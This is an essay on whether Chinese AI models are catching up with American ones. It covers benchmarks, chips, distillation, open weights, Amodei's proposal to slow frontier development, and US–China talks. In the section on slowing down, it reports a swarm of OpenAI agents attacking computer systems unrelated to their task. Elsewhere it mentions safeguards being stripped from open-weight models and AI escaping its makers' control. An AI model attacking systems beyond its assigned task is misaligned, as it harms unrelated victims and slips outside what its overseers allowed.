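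Stanford's figure is harder still to interpret because it comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,460, the gap is 2.7 percent, and voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 percent without changing how people vote.

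CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, show how much the difference depends on the task.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| University mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Hard hacking exercises | 32% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 on the combined scale that CAISI built from all its tests, which means its odds of success on a given task are about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. A user would notice no difference between them on school mathematics but a large one when attacking a computer network.

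Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits a particular era and that relying on one fixed set becomes misleading over time. As models approach full marks on old tests, their scores bunch together however much their abilities differ. This seems to be the main reason to distrust the claim that the gap has closed.

These figures cover only released models, and scaling01 suspects that much of China's apparent catching up comes from American companies holding back their best models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but no outside group has studied them the way METR studied Anthropic's.

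### Chips, copying and open weights

In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI tracked, and China about 15 percent. The leading machines grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a fivefold advantage is equivalent to a head start of

**ln 5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.76 years, or about 21 months.**

China would trail the United States by nearly two years if companies had to discover everything themselves and computing power were all that mattered. The measured gap is about a third of that. Larger staffs can't explain the difference, since DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI. Chinese companies do have more computing power than the count of machines in China suggests, because they rent chips abroad. But much of the difference probably exists because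 followers know which ideas worked and so need fewer resources than leaders.

The United States uses export controls to keep its advantage in chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Without the newest Dutch lithography machines, Chinese chip makers have to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and spoils more chips. Chinese AI companies therefore rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects a year or more between its major models if it loses access to chips abroad, twice the present interval.

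Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if new Chinese models were no further behind at release. Suppose they are five months behind at release, and the gap then grows by a month every month until the next one. With a release every six months, the gap ranges from 5 to 11 months and averages 8. With a release every year, it ranges from 5 to 17 and averages 11. Several Chinese companies release models at different times, which partly offsets this widening. The same pattern explains how Kimi K3 could fall from third in July to ninth by September, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports.

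Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another cheap way to follow the leading developers. A company can collect a strong model's answers as training examples, or have the strong model grade the attempts of the model being trained. On 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. How much distillation helps is uncertain. Reuters quoted one unnamed US official who considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who considered it one reason among several.

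Test scores don't show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. scaling01 found that leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain that, but so could training aimed at well-known benchmarks. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is also consistent with distillation, because American companies block many hacking requests and so leave less to copy, but Moonshot may not have trained the model for hacking. It will be a better test if American companies manage to stop distillation, because the gap should then widen if Chinese companies had relied on it. Either way, a company can't easily surpass a model by copying its outputs.

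Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards and the developers can't withdraw the models. AISI therefore treats the gap, which it puts at four to seven months, as the time defenders have to repair their systems before many more people can use the hacking ability of the leading models. AISI also estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But publishing the weights also gives away any advantage China might have had over its rivals, since American companies can download the models the same day.

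Beijing has begun to guard some of its own technology. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Whatever the motive, a government that expected only to borrow technology from abroad would have little reason to propose such controls.

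### Whether AI is the main race

Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, though Stanford's researchers warn that the comparison leaves out Chinese state funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres. By comparison, the Pentagon spends around $140 billion a year on all research and development, and the whole Apollo programme cost a little over $300 billion in today's money.

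The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, under 2 percent of its total request. In China, the largest sums go to other sectors, such as clean energy, where the energy think tank Ember put investment at $625 billion in 2024. Company spending is also a poor guide to strategic importance, since investors pay for expected profits, and a data centre used to write advertisements earns money without weakening any rival country.

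Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination. He also asks why people treat models as decisive while paying less attention to factories, energy, engineers and alliances. Ding's argument about diffusion supports this doubt, since a country can trail in models and still gain more from them if its industries adopt them faster.

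A seven-month lead matters most when a state can use a new model immediately. An intelligence agency could use a better hacking model the day it arrives and steal a great deal in seven months. The lead would matter little for a fighter jet that takes 12 years to reach its first unit, or in a long war of attrition, where China's drone-parts factories would matter more.

The best argument for prioritizing AI is that it speeds up AI research, so a small lead might grow. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead when AI doubles their pace, and Chinese companies get the same speedup when they reach that level seven months later. In those seven months the Americans make 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese make seven, so the lead doubles. After that both move at double speed, and the Americans stay twice as far ahead in ability as before but still only seven months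 ahead by the calendar. The lead would keep growing only if the American pace kept doubling.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, which is consistent with the wide gap in the November scores. But one pair of scores is weak evidence, and the summer's two best Chinese models were several months old by then.

### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside each company, then setting limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching an agreement that includes China. He thinks an extra year or two before models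 reach critical abilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how long democracies could slow down on their own. With a seven-month lead, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before Chinese companies caught up. Either would delay any given ability by only seven months, well short of a year or two. If Chinese progress depends partly on copying, it would slow too, and the pause could last longer.

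Amodei proposes widening the lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures, including limits on chips and chip-making equipment for China and action against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. In November 2026, he added an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he still wanted to keep the export controls.

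Qian replies that no lead would feel large enough. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data instead. Qian argues that none of these would let China overtake during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn more of it into computing power. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

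Qian is right that without a target, nobody can tell when a policy has succeeded. But there are reasons besides anxiety to want a large lead. Estimates of the current lead differ by several months, and nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research. A cautious government might delay AI development by half the lowest credible estimate of its lead, which is only about two months if that estimate is four. So the dispute over how large a lead is enough matters less than whether China would slow down too.

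### Who wanted a race

Some critics say that AI companies persuaded Washington there was a race in order to escape regulation. OpenAI did use the idea to seek relief from regulation in March 2025, when it asked the White House to shield it from state AI laws and protect its right to train on copyrighted work, and warned that China would otherwise win. Anthropic, which favours regulation, used the idea for a different purpose, arguing in a May 2026 essay about 2028 that democracies must lead and should stop making it easier for China to catch up. After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the country couldn't risk slowing development with excessive regulation.

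The idea of an AI race didn't come only from companies. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and the company lobbied against them. By September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported pacing, but President Trump refused. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Companies seem to have strengthened a belief that governments had their own reasons to hold, and then couldn't easily weaken it.

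Bauschard's strongest point is that Amodei warns advanced AI might escape its makers' control, yet also treats an American lead as protection. If the warning is right, the country that builds advanced AI first could also be the first to lose control of it. The usual answer is that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, but that holds only if the leader uses its extra months to take precautions.

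### The talks of autumn 2026

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had an obvious reason to object, since the plan asked China to cooperate while keeping in place the chip controls that hold the country back. Even so, around President Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

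Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

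None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. A channel for incidents requires little of either side and would help if, for example, one country's runaway agents attacked the other's hospitals. A limit on pace would require each government to check what the other's companies are training. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Today's satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
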